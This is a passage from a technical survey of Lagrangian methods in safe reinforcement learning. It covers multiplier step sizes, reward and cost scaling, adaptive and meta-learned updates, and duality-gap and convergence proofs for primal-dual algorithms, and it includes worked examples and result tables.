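In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) attribute instability to the shape of the Lagrangian and say that augmenting it fixes the problem. Their algorithm, ALGD, uses a diffusion policy, which generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in several steps. Such a policy can represent several separate groups of good actions, whereas the usual Gaussian policy centres on one. ALGD gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−E/β), where β is a temperature and the "energy" E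 is the negative Lagrangian computed from the reward and cost critics. The slope of E guides the noise removal, but it is unreliable early in training because the critics are irregular functions of the action and the multiplier fluctuates.

ALGD replaces the energy with an augmented version, which adds the curvature ρ∇Q_C∇Q_Cᵀ near the cost limit. Here Q_C is the cost critic, and the gradients are with respect to the action. The added matrix has the same form as the friction term in the spring model and shares its weakness, since it adds curvature only along the direction in which the predicted cost changes. For a robot with 12 joints, it does nothing to smooth an irregular reward critic in the other 11 directions.

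Cheng and colleagues also claim that the augmented energy leaves the distribution of actions unchanged at the optimal multiplier. The two-action example contradicts this. At a temperature of 0.1 and a multiplier of about 1.04, the plain energy gives A the correct probability of 0.4. Adding the penalty with ρ = 1 lowers that probability to about 0.2, because ALGD penalizes the squared distance of each action's cost from the limit, while the constraint applies only to the average cost. In this example, a lower multiplier would restore 0.4. With more actions, the penalty would favour those whose individual costs are close to the limit.

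The experiments partly support the diagnosis. With a diffusion policy, the plain Lagrangian produced an unstable multiplier and repeated violations, while the augmented version was steadier and reached the cost limit sooner. ALGD met the limit on every Safety Gym and simulated-robot task tested. But when Cheng and colleagues added the same augmentation to SAC with a Gaussian policy, they found no consistent improvement, which they attribute to the Gaussian policy's limited flexibility. Most constrained reinforcement learning uses Gaussian policies, so the augmentation is not a general fix.

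Belouadah and colleagues argue that, in the augmented method, noisy training can make the multiplier grow too fast and oscillate when one coefficient sets both the penalty in the policy step and the multiplier's step size. The method of multipliers can use a large multiplier step because it first solves the policy problem almost completely. A deep reinforcement learning algorithm instead updates the multiplier λ after a small policy change, based on a noisy cost estimate.

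The two-action example shows that sharing can matter even without noise. Let the policy step size be 0.1 and let ρ = 0.1 also serve as the multiplier's step size. With u = p − 0.4 and v = λ − 1, simultaneous updates are

u ← 0.99u − 0.1v and v ← v + 0.1u.

Multiplying out shows that u² + v² + 0.1uv stays constant, so the oscillation never dies out. The damping from the penalty only cancels the growth from simultaneous updates. If the multiplier is updated first, the amplitude shrinks by about 0.5% per step. A larger ρ would damp the oscillation faster, but if the coefficient is shared, it would also feed more measurement noise into the multiplier.

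Their own algorithm, CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimization), separates the two coefficients and adapts the penalty to the slope of the cost. Its effective multiplier is

λ + φ·max(0, g) / |∇g|²,

where φ is a fraction between 0 and 1. To a first approximation, the shortest parameter change that brings the cost back to the limit has length g/|∇g|, and a step of size 1 on the penalty term covers the fraction φ of it. With φ = 0.3 and a violation of 10, the penalty adds 0.75 to the multiplier if the slope is 2, and 12 if the slope is 0.5. In practice the algorithm smooths and caps the factor 1/|∇g|², because the measured slope is noisy.

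Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine tasks with five seeds each. They recorded how many epochs (batches of 20,000 steps) each algorithm needed to get back under the limit after a violation:

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.8 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 26.3 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 |

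CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks. APPO recovered faster on eight and nearly tied it on the ninth, so either kind of quadratic penalty seems to speed up recovery. CSPO had fewer violations than APPO on every task. APPO had more violations than PPO-Lagrangian on four tasks, including Hopper (129 against 83).

These results do not test the claim about a shared coefficient, because the APPO baseline used a penalty coefficient of 0.2 and a separate multiplier learning rate of 0.035. APPO also differed from CSPO in when the penalty starts and how it scales, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of CSPO's lead.

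Ding and colleagues came closer to isolating the penalty's effect by raising its coefficient on the walking robot while keeping the multiplier's learning rate fixed. By their criteria, the robot met its limits when the coefficient was 1, 10 or 20 times the learning rate, but failed at 50 and 100 times. A strong penalty can thus keep the robot from meeting its limits even when the multiplier's learning rate isn't raised with it, although differences between seeds were about as large as this effect. The default setting, which uses the same value for the coefficient and the learning rate, met the limits.

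Belouadah and colleagues varied the multiplier's learning rate. CSPO's final performance changed little, while PPO-Lagrangian's cost oscillations depended strongly on the rate. The multiplier's update speed matters less when a penalty in the policy step also helps enforce the constraint.

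## Step sizes, timescales and the scale of costs and rewards

Without a penalty term in the policy step, only the multiplier enforces the limit, so how fast it changes matters a great deal. The classical convergence proofs require it to change much more slowly than the policy. Borkar (2005) introduced this approach in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, and Tessler and colleagues reused it to prove that RCPO converges.

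### Why the proofs need a slow multiplier

Let η_θ(n) and η_λ(n) be the two step sizes at update n. RCPO's proof requires that

Σ η_θ(n) = Σ η_λ(n) = ∞

Σ (η_θ(n)² + η_λ(n)²) < ∞

η_λ(n)/η_θ(n) → 0.

Because the step sizes have infinite sums, the policy and the multiplier can move any distance from their starting values. The finite sum of squares keeps accumulated sampling noise bounded. The last condition makes the multiplier change more and more slowly relative to the policy. For example, η_θ(n) = n^(−0.6) and η_λ(n) = 1/n meet all three conditions, and η_λ(n)/η_θ(n) is about 0.025 after 10,000 updates.

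On the policy's timescale, the multiplier is eventually almost constant. The policy then performs ordinary gradient ascent on L with a fixed λ, and it approaches a stationary point θ(λ), where the gradient is zero. On the multiplier's timescale, the policy has always adapted already, so the multiplier moves on average at the rate

λ′ = J_C(θ(λ)) − d.

If θ(λ) is the best policy for λ, this motion is gradient descent on the dual function D. By the chain rule, the slope of D is

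∇_θL · dθ/dλ − (J_C(θ(λ)) − d),

and the first term vanishes because the gradient ∇_θL is zero at the maximum. Economists call this the envelope theorem, and Borkar's analysis uses it. Since D is convex, the descent leads to λ*.

RCPO also trains a critic. In the proof, the critic updates on a third timescale, faster than the other two. *A policy gradient approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also uses three step-size schedules, and *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) gives the multiplier its own schedule.

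With a neural policy, gradient ascent may stop at a policy that is only locally best. The multiplier then follows the slope of the Lagrangian at that policy, which can differ from the slope of D, so it need not reach λ*. Tessler and colleagues therefore prove convergence only to a local saddle point. To show that this point is feasible, they assume that every local minimum of the cost meets the limit and that the multiplier has no upper bound. If the policy's cost stayed above the limit, λ would grow until cost dominated the objective, and the policy would descend to one of those minima. This argument does not guarantee anything about the return.

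The multiplier can also converge while the policy does not. In the two-action example, θ(λ) jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 at λ = 1. Let α again be the multiplier's speed relative to the policy. In continuous time, a run that starts at λ = 0 ends with p swinging between 0 and 0.8, while λ stays within 0.4√α of its correct value. Reducing α from 0.04 to 0.0001 lowers the bound on the multiplier's error from 0.08 to 0.004, but p swings just as widely. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) excludes such cases by assuming that each multiplier has a unique resting policy, which changes continuously with the multiplier.

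### The price of a slow multiplier

Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier allows many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. The step-size schedules in the proofs make this problem much worse. In the earlier overshoot example, a steady violation of 10 raised the multiplier from 0 to 5 in 50 updates at a constant step size of 0.01. With η_λ(n) = 0.01/n, the multiplier reaches only about 1.4 after a million updates and needs more than 10²¹ to reach 5, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows only like the logarithm of n.

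Practical step sizes are nearly constant and don't meet the conditions of the proofs. In RCPO's robot experiments, the multiplier's learning rate was 600 times smaller than the policy's and decayed by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁹ to avoid oscillations. If this decay applies at every update, the rate barely changes during a run of a million steps. The multiplier's learning rates would add up to only 500 over infinitely many updates, while the proof needs an infinite sum.

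### Rescaling the rewards

A suitable step size also depends on the units of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by k, the Lagrangian becomes

kJ_R − λ(J_C − d) = k[J_R − (λ/k)(J_C − d)],

so the best policy stays the same and the optimal multiplier becomes kλ*. The multiplier is a price in units of return per unit of cost, and the price goes up when the return is counted in smaller units.

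In the two-action example with k = 10, action A has a reward of 10. The Lagrangian is p(10 − λ) + 0.4λ, and the optimal multiplier is 10. Suppose training starts at λ = 0 and the policy always chooses A until λ passes its optimal value:

| | Original rewards | Rewards × 10, same η_λ | Rewards × 10, η_λ × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal multiplier | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| η_λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rise of λ per update | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
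| Updates until λ passes its optimum | 17 | 167 | 17 |

With the old step size, the policy exceeds the limit for ten times as long. A nonzero initial multiplier and all the PID gains must also be multiplied by k. Policy gradients become ten times larger, so plain gradient ascent needs a policy step size ten times smaller. Adam makes this last change largely unnecessary because its updates barely depend on the gradient's overall scale.

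Tessler and colleagues list invariance to reward scale among RCPO's advantages. The solution is invariant because the learned multiplier can adjust to a new scale, but how long the adjustment takes depends on the scale.

Stooke and colleagues confirmed the scaling rule on PointGoal1 and DoggoGoal2. Training with the plain update looked the same for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10 when the integral gains were 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 respectively. They add that the balance between reward and cost can also shift considerably during a run, so even a well-chosen gain may not suit all of it.

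### Balancing the two gradients

To remove the dependence on reward scale, Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradient lengths,

b = |∇J_R| / |∇J_C|,

and update the policy in the direction

(1 − u)∇J_R − ub∇J_C, with u = λ/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, reward and cost now contribute vectors of equal length. If the rewards grow tenfold, so does b, and the same λ keeps the same relative influence.

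Scaling by the ratio b also makes the optimal multiplier 1. At a solution where the limit is active, the two terms cancel, so ∇J_R = λb∇J_C. The left side has length |∇J_R| and the right side has length λ|∇J_R|, so λ must be 1. This holds for exact, nonzero gradients. Noise in estimated gradients affects their lengths, so in practice the multiplier can settle at a different value.

The main test used PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, an integral gain of 0.001, a proportional gain of 0.1 and rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the ratio, the three runs differed greatly. Their multipliers were spaced by roughly equal factors, and the one for the largest rewards had not reached its full value by the end. With the ratio, costs and returns developed almost identically at all three scales. An alternative ratio, which compares how far the policy's action probabilities would move under each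 objective alone, also worked but gave less uniform results. These tests show that one set of gains can work across several reward scales, but not that the ratio beats well-tuned gains on a single task.

The formula works poorly when the cost gradient is close to zero, for example because the policy rarely incurs a cost. With |∇J_R| = 2 and |∇J_C| = 0.01, b is 200. The cost term always has length u|∇J_R|, so a cost gradient that is mostly noise can influence the update as much as the reward gradient does. This has no effect while λ is zero, but λ may stay positive for many updates after an overshoot. Stooke and colleagues smooth b with a running average that keeps 90% of its old value, which reduces short spikes in b. A lower bound on |∇J_C| would also be a sensible precaution.

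Without the ratio, a near-zero cost gradient causes a different problem. If the policy breaks the limit but the batch gives no information about how to reduce cost, λ rises without effect. When a useful gradient appears, the penalty may be far too strong.

### Cost units, episode length and discounting

Multiplying the costs and the limit by m divides the optimal multiplier by m. It also makes each violation, and therefore each plain update, m times larger, so the step size must be divided by m² to keep the number of updates the same. For example, if action A costs 10 and the limit is 4, the optimal multiplier is 0.1, but with η_λ = 0.1 a single update at p = 1 raises λ by 0.6. A step size of 0.001 restores the original 17 updates.

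The table lists the adjustments that keep training the same, assuming the policy optimizer's updates don't depend on the overall size of the gradient. The rules for cost and episode length are derived rather than measured.

| Change | Optimal and initial λ | η_λ of the plain update, PID gains | η_λ with Adam on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards × 10 | × 10 | × 10 | × 10 |
| Costs and limit × 10 | ÷ 10 | ÷ 100 | ÷ 10 |
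| Episodes 10 times as long, limit × 10 | same | ÷ 10 | same |

Adam needs different adjustments because its steps hardly depend on the size of the violation. If episodes get longer but the limit stays the same, the allowed cost per step falls and the task itself becomes harder.

Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10 among their settings. Anyone reusing their gains with unscaled costs would have to divide the gains by 100 if the multiplier update and the policy step both use the scaled cost, or by 10 if only the policy step does.

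Raising the discount factor acts like lengthening the episode. Going from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the discounted sum of a steady cost by up to 10, so a multiplier updated from discounted costs changes up to 10 times faster. Using different discount factors for reward and cost also changes the optimal multiplier. *Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) used 0.99 for rewards and 0.6 for costs. With these values, the discounted sum of a steady reward is 100 times its per-step value, while that of a steady cost is only 2.5 times.

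This may be one reason some of their multipliers had to be so large. Their tuned initial values for SAC-Lagrangian ranged from 10 for a walking humanoid to 1,000 for a robot arm that pushes a box without toppling it. With RCPO's single critic, the tuned value for the same box task was 10, so the right scale also depends on the algorithm.

Many implementations standardize advantages, which removes some of these units. OmniSafe has separate options for standardizing reward and cost advantages. Standardizing both makes the effective multiplier λσ_R/σ_C, where σ_R and σ_C are the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages. This is similar to Stooke's ratio. The multiplier update still uses the violation in its original units, so a suitable step size still depends on the cost scale.

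*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) studies GRPO, an algorithm that judges each attempt at a task against a group of other attempts instead of using a critic. The paper recommends normalizing reward and cost separately before combining them. If the combined signal R − λC is normalized instead, a change in λ also changes the normalization, which alters the policy update in unintended ways. *SafeDojo* (2026) takes the same approach for robot policies that take images and language as input.

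Normalizing costs separately from rewards exaggerates rare costs. If one attempt out of eight has a cost of 1 and the rest have 0, its normalized cost advantage is about 2.6. If four attempts have a cost of 1, each of those four has an advantage of 1.

### The initial multiplier and the cap

A multiplier's initial value matters more when the multiplier changes slowly. In RCPO's grid world, the multiplier's learning rate was 0.000025, and Tessler and colleagues started the multiplier at 0.6 to shorten the initial phase. Even if the crash probability stayed 0.5 above its limit, the multiplier would take 48,000 updates to rise from zero to 0.6. If the multiplier starts too high, the agent may learn to avoid all cost before it discovers any reward. Tessler and colleagues raise this concern about large fixed penalties, which can lead the policy to a poor local optimum early in training. A learned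 multiplier that starts high and falls slowly carries the same risk. With Stooke's gradient ratio, 1 is the natural initial value, although Stooke and colleagues started at 0.

For a fixed policy, L is linear in λ, so the best multiplier is 0 when the cost is below the limit and the cap λ_max when it is above. An algorithm that solved for the multiplier exactly, instead of taking small steps, would therefore jump between these two values. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this a bang-bang response and notes that it occurs even with exact cost estimates. A large step size has nearly the same effect. At η_λ = 1, a violation of 10 moves the multiplier from 0 to a cap of 10 in one update.

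The paper replaces this jump with a continuous response by adding a quadratic term in λ. In the simplest version, the multiplier minimizes −λg + (c/2)λ², which gives λ = g/c for positive violations below the cap. This is proportional control with gain 1/c and no integral term, so the multiplier again stays positive only while the constraint is violated.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the step size from the cap on the multiplier, λ_max. The paper uses the multiplier to adjust a trained model during deployment, but the rule could also be used in training. A sweep over eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 sets λ_max to the largest value up to which the return stays above 75% of its unpenalized level. The update then uses λ_max as its step size and the top of the budget range as the scale of the cost. Dividing the violation by that scale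 removes its units, and the step size then automatically follows the rules in the table above. The average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap, so on average the cap rarely limited it. The method requires a separate sweep for every environment.

### Update frequency and batch size

Taking more policy steps per multiplier update has the same effect as reducing η_λ. In the undamped two-action example, a given error in the multiplier causes a swing in p proportional to 1/√α. Taking eight policy steps per multiplier update divides α by 8 and makes the swing 2.8 times as wide, unless p reaches its bounds. Stooke and colleagues make eight passes over each batch per multiplier update, but PPO's clipping limits how far the policy can move during those passes.

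Their batches contain 128 steps from each of 104 parallel environments, or 13,312 steps. Since an episode lasts 1,000 steps, about 13 episodes end in an average batch. Each began about eight iterations earlier, so the measured cost comes from several policies and is on average about four iterations old. This delay adds to the lag of the multiplier.

Larger batches reduce the noise in each estimate, but under the plain update they don't reduce the error that accumulates in the multiplier if it has to respond equally fast per episode. In the earlier example with batches of 20 episodes and η_λ = 0.01, the random errors added up to about 0.45 after 100 updates. Batches of 80 episodes halve the error of each estimate, but the multiplier then needs a step size of 0.04 to respond as fast, and the accumulated error after the same 2,000 episodes is still about 0.45. The proportional term does benefit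 from larger batches, because it depends on the latest estimate rather than a sum.

### Adapting step sizes during training

Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the policy's step size to the current multiplier. On a task with a simulated car, they found that the better of two learning rates was 0.0006 at a fixed multiplier of 1 and 0.0003 at a multiplier of 5. A larger multiplier makes the gradient of the Lagrangian change faster along the policy's path, so a safe step has to be shorter. Their practical rules are

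η_θ = H₁/(λ + H₂) or η_θ = H₁/(λ + H₂)²,

with different constants for each rule. With H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3, the linear version lowers the learning rate from 0.00033 at λ = 0 to 0.000125 at λ = 5. For plain gradient ascent, the usual division by 1 + λ is the same kind of rule with H₂ = 1. Under Adam that division has little effect, while a change in the learning rate still works.

The analysis also gives a bound that makes the multiplier's own trade-off explicit. If G bounds the size of the violation, the best multiplier after K updates has a dual value within

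|λ₀ − λ*|²/(2η_λK) + η_λG²/2 + average policy error

of the minimum. A small η_λ makes the first term large, and a large η_λ makes the second term large. With an initial error of 5, G = 25 and K = 1,000, the first two terms add up to 4.4 at η_λ = 0.01 and to 31 at η_λ = 0.1. The best choice, about 0.006, gives 4.0.

The policy rules come from minimizing bounds on the policy error, assuming that the Lagrangian is strongly curved in the policy parameters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is generally false in reinforcement learning. Even when it holds, only the quadratic rule's bound shows that a step brings the policy closer to its optimum, because the linear rule's bound is larger than the distance before the step.

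In experiments with PPO-Lagrangian and PID control, both rules beat four constant learning rates on two tasks and matched the best one on the other two. Chen and colleagues then multiplied the constant learning rate and H₁ by eight factors between 0.2 and 4 on the car task, where the cost limit was 10:

| | Average return | Average return without factor 0.2 | Settings that met the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
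| Constant | 514 | 527 | 5 of 8 |
| Linear rule | 529 | 533 | 4 of 8 |
| Quadratic rule | 531 | 534 | 5 of 8 |

The adaptive rules mainly protected against a learning rate that was too low. They didn't make the policy more likely to meet the limit.

*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) introduces MetaL, which learns the multiplier's step size instead. The step size is a constant times *e^a*, and MetaL trains *a* alongside the policy. In each iteration, the algorithm updates λ, then trains the actor and a single critic for R − λC on part of a batch. It measures the critic's prediction error on the rest of the batch, differentiates through these updates to find how changing *a* would have affected that error, and adjusts *a* to reduce it.

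MetaL was tested on four simulated control tasks with various constraint limits, some of which no policy could meet. The baseline was the same algorithm with a fixed learning rate for the multiplier.

| | Return | Excess cost above the limit | Return − 1,000 × excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| Fixed learning rate for λ | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |
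| Fixed λ = 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |

MetaL's advantage depends on the weight of 1,000 in the last column. It broke the limits by more than the baseline did, so the baseline would score higher at any weight above about 3,900. When the limit was achievable, the step size rose during early violations and fell once the cost was near the limit. When the limit was unachievable, the step size shrank almost to zero and the multiplier froze, which preserved the return. This is useful if the limit is a soft preference. But the critic's prediction error doesn't measure whether a limit is achievable, so the method might also freeze the multiplier when a feasible policy exists.

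Meta SAC-Lag uses the same technique to learn the cost limit and the entropy weight τ, which controls how random the policy is. It does not learn the multiplier's step size, and it takes its initial multiplier from the values tuned for SAC-Lagrangian. It had fewer violations than SAC-Lagrangian on three of five tasks and more on the other two. Learning the cost limit is suitable only when the designer is free to change it.

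*CSPO* tests a simpler form of adaptation, in which φ, the fraction of the violation that each step tries to correct, varies with the size of the violation. Varying φ kept to the limit about as well as fixing it but didn't consistently earn more reward. The fixed φ did need tuning, to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion.

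## Zero duality gap and guarantees for the average policy

Searching for an optimal multiplier only makes sense if the duality gap is zero. A concave objective and a convex feasible set normally guarantee this, but a reinforcement learning problem may have neither.

Consider a task with two steps. In the first state the agent continues with probability p and otherwise stops, and in the second it continues with probability q. Continuing twice earns a reward of 1, so J_R = pq. The policy p = q = 1 earns 1 and p = q = 0 earns 0, but the policy halfway between them earns 0.25 instead of 0.5, so J_R is not concave. It is not convex either, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) both earn 0 and the policy halfway between them earns 0.25. If pq were the cost and the limit were 0.2, those two policies would be feasible and the halfway policy would not. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample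 Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove with an example of their own that both problems can occur in a CMDP. (This is a different group from the one behind PPO-EAL.)

### Why the gap is still zero

Paternain and colleagues avoid the difficulty by describing a policy through its occupancy measure, the discounted visits ν(s, a) also used in the convergence proof for the augmented Lagrangian. Return and cost are both linear in ν. The proof has four steps.

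First, any average of two achievable occupancy measures is achievable, because the equations that define them are linear. If ν is the average, a policy that chooses a in state s with probability ν(s, a) divided by the total visits to s under ν produces the averaged visits. In the two-step task without discounting, averaging the visits of "always continue" and "always stop" gives the policy p = 0.5, q = 1, which earns 0.5, the average of the two policies' returns.

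The best return J*(d) is a concave function of the cost limit d, because averaging the visit frequencies of the best policies for two limits also averages their returns and costs.

Third, the Slater condition puts d strictly inside the range of limits that some policy can meet. At such a point, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it and nowhere lies below it:

J*(d′) ≤ J*(d) + λ(d′ − d) for every d′.

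The slope λ cannot be negative, because loosening the limit never lowers the best return.

Fourth, every policy π meets the limit d′ = J_C(π). Its return is therefore at most J*(d) + λ(J_C(π) − d), which rearranges to L(π, λ) ≤ J*(d). This holds for all policies, so D(λ) ≤ J*(d). Since D is never below J*(d), D(λ) = J*(d). For the last two steps, Paternain and colleagues use a general theorem that also covers several constraints.

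Without the Slater condition, the duality gap can be zero even though no finite multiplier is optimal. For example, in a task with a continuous action a between 0 and 1, reward a and cost a², a cost limit of 0 makes a = 0 the only feasible action, so the best return is 0. The dual function is 1/(4λ) for λ ≥ 0.5, which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it.

The proof also relies on a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies agents that must perform well under the worst case in a range of transition probabilities. The worst case can change with the policy, so return and cost can no longer be described by one linear formula. The paper constructs an example with a positive duality gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single set of probabilities.

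### When the policy is a neural network

A neural network can represent only some policies, and matching the average of two policies' visit frequencies may require one that it cannot represent. The two-action example is an extreme case if only deterministic policies are allowed. Only p = 0 is then feasible, and its return is 0. The minimum of the dual function is still 0.4, because either p = 0 or p = 1 maximizes the Lagrangian at every multiplier. The duality gap is therefore 0.4, which is the best return that a feasible randomized policy could earn.

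Paternain and colleagues bound the loss for richer classes. Suppose that for any policy, the network has a setting for which, in every state, the absolute differences between its action probabilities and the policy's add up to at most ε. Let B_R and B_C bound the reward and cost per step. These differences also change which states the agent visits later, so the visits can differ by up to ε/(1 − γ)² in total. The cost then changes by at most κ = B_Cε/(1 − γ)².

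Now take the best policy under the tighter limit d − κ and replace it by the closest network policy. The network policy meets the original limit d. Its return is below J*(d) by at most

(B_R + λ_κB_C) ε/(1 − γ)²,

where λ_κ is the optimal multiplier for the tighter limit. The first term is the approximation error in the return, and the second is the price of tightening the limit. The lowest value of the network's dual function lies between this policy's return and J*(d), so the same expression bounds the duality gap within the class.

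The denominator in the published theorem is 1 − γ, but it should be (1 − γ)². The proof normalizes the visits so that they sum to 1, then omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) that converts them back into returns. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it presses a stop button, γ is 0.99, and the network must give each of its two actions a probability of at least 0.05%. Then ε is 0.001, and the best return drops from 100 to about 95.2. This loss of about 4.8 exceeds the published bound of 0.1 but is within the corrected bound of 10.

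The bound is small only if the network can approximate almost any distribution over actions. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that common policy networks usually cannot, because they output just the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. For example, a Gaussian policy, however large its network, cannot closely approximate a policy that sometimes swerves left around an obstacle and sometimes right.

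Their experiment varied a different limitation by making the policy treat larger or smaller groups of neighbouring cells in a grid world as one state. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The duality gap grew with the size of the groups, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

### The multiplier bound and the natural policy gradient method

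A zero duality gap doesn't guarantee that small alternating updates will find the solution. Ding and colleagues proved a convergence rate for one method that uses such updates, natural policy gradient primal-dual (NPG-PD), which they had introduced in 2020.

NPG-PD needs an upper bound on the multiplier, and the Slater margin ξ provides one. The earlier argument for λ* also covers nearly optimal multipliers: if D(λ) is at most a, then λ ≤ (a − J_R(π₀))/ξ, where π₀ is a policy whose cost is ξ below the limit. In the two-action example, the margin is 0.4 and π₀ earns 0, so any multiplier with a dual value of at most 0.5 is at most 1.25. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so λ* ≤ 1/((1 − γ)ξ). A user who knows the margin can compute this bound before training.

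NPG-PD caps the multiplier at twice this value, λ_max = 2/((1 − γ)ξ). Its two updates are

θ ← θ + η_θF⁻¹(∇J_R − λ∇J_C)

λ ← min(λ_max, max(0, λ + η_λ(J_C − d))).

The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly a parameter change alters the policy's action probabilities. Multiplying by its inverse (or a pseudo-inverse, if F has none) makes the step depend on the change in behaviour and not on how the network encodes it. If the policy stores one number for each action in each state and turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax, the policy update becomes

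new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp(η_θ(A_R − λA_C)/(1 − γ)).

Each update makes an action whose reward advantage exceeds λ times its cost advantage more likely relative to one whose reward advantage does not. In the two-action example, where episodes last one step and γ can be set to 0, each update multiplies the odds of choosing A by exp(η_θ(1 − λ)).

For rewards and costs between 0 and 1, exact values instead of estimates, and T updates with η_θ = 2 log|A| and η_λ = 2(1 − γ)/√T, where |A| is the number of actions, Ding and colleagues prove that

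average of (J* − J_R) ≤ 7/((1 − γ)²√T)

average of (J_C − d) ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ)/((1 − γ)²√T).

Unusually, neither bound depends on the number of states. Their bound for an ordinary policy gradient that stores probabilities directly shrinks only like T^(−1/4) and gets looser as the numbers of states and actions increase. It also requires an initial policy that already earns at least the best feasible return.

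The constants are too large to predict real training times. At γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, and bringing the first bound down to 1 takes 4.9 billion updates. If the algorithm must estimate values from sampled episodes, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes. A policy class that leaves out some policies adds an error that more training does not remove.

### Where averaging enters the proof

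A policy update in NPG-PD improves the combination J_R − λJ_C, but either the return or the cost can get worse. The proof therefore uses two quantities that shrink on average: the shortfall in return at update t, s_t = J* − J_R(π_t), and the constraint violation, g_t.

The first distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the optimal policy to the current one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Apart from small errors, each update reduces this distance in proportion to how far the current policy's Lagrangian value is below the optimal policy's. Summing over the T updates cancels the intermediate distances, so the total reduction cannot exceed the initial distance, which is at most log|A| if the initial policy is uniform. The average of s_t + λ_t g_t is therefore small, although any single term can be large.

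The second distance is that between the multiplier λ_t and any fixed number λ from 0 to λ_max. The multiplier update implies

(λ_(t+1) − λ)² ≤ (λ_t − λ)² + 2η_λg_t(λ_t − λ) + η_λ²g_t².

Adding these inequalities again cancels the intermediate distances. With λ₀ = 0, what remains is

average of (λ − λ_t)g_t ≤ λ²/(2η_λT) + η_λ/(2(1 − γ)²).

In the sum of the two results, the changing multiplier λ_t drops out:

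average of s_t + λ · (average of g_t) ≤ E,

where E is of order 1/√T if η_λ is proportional to 1/√T. Setting λ = 0 bounds the average shortfall in return.

Setting λ = λ_max gives a bound on the average violation x. The average shortfall could be negative, since policies that break the limit may earn more than J*. But by the slope inequality, exceeding the limit by x raises the return by at most λ*x, so (λ_max − λ*)x ≤ E. Because λ_max is at least 2λ*, x is at most 2E/λ_max. This is why the cap is twice the bound on λ*. The slope inequality applies to a single policy, so this step needs one policy whose return and cost equal the averages over all iterates. Averaging the iterates' visits gives such a policy.

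### Faster rates for the average

*A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) proves a convergence rate of log(T)/√T and calls an improvement beyond 1/√T unlikely, because the dual function has kinks. In the two-action example, its slope jumps from −0.6 to 0.4 at λ = 1. Gradient methods that use no other information about a function with kinks cannot in general converge faster than 1/√T.

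Two groups found ways around this later in 2021. Li, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, smooth out the kinks by rewarding the policy for randomness, with weight τ. They also add a quadratic term in the multiplier and use Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum that speeds up descent on smooth functions. To reach an accuracy of ε, their algorithm needs computation of order 1/ε instead of 1/ε², ignoring logarithms. This is the best possible order even for convex problems with convex constraints.

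*Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that this proof assumes an ergodic process under every policy, which roughly means that the agent keeps returning to all states, whereas a safe agent should avoid some states altogether. It raises a similar objection to *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021), which requires every state to be a possible starting state and reaches its fast rate only for a problem with an added entropy reward.

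Liu and colleagues' own algorithm, PMD-PD, reaches log(T)/T without either assumption. It still needs the Slater condition, a stored probability for each action in each state, and exact values, but the user doesn't have to know the margin ξ. In each round, the policy takes several steps with the multiplier

λ + η_λg

and a penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy. The added η_λg is the same kind of proportional term as in PI control. The multiplier update is

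λ ← max(−η_λg, λ + η_λg),

which keeps λ + η_λg from becoming negative in the next round.

On a random CMDP with 20 states and 10 actions, the average errors of PMD-PD shrank almost in proportion to 1/T, while the average return shortfall of NPG-PD shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√T. When PMD-PD estimates values from sampled episodes instead of using exact ones, it needs about 1/ε³ samples.

### What a user would have to deploy

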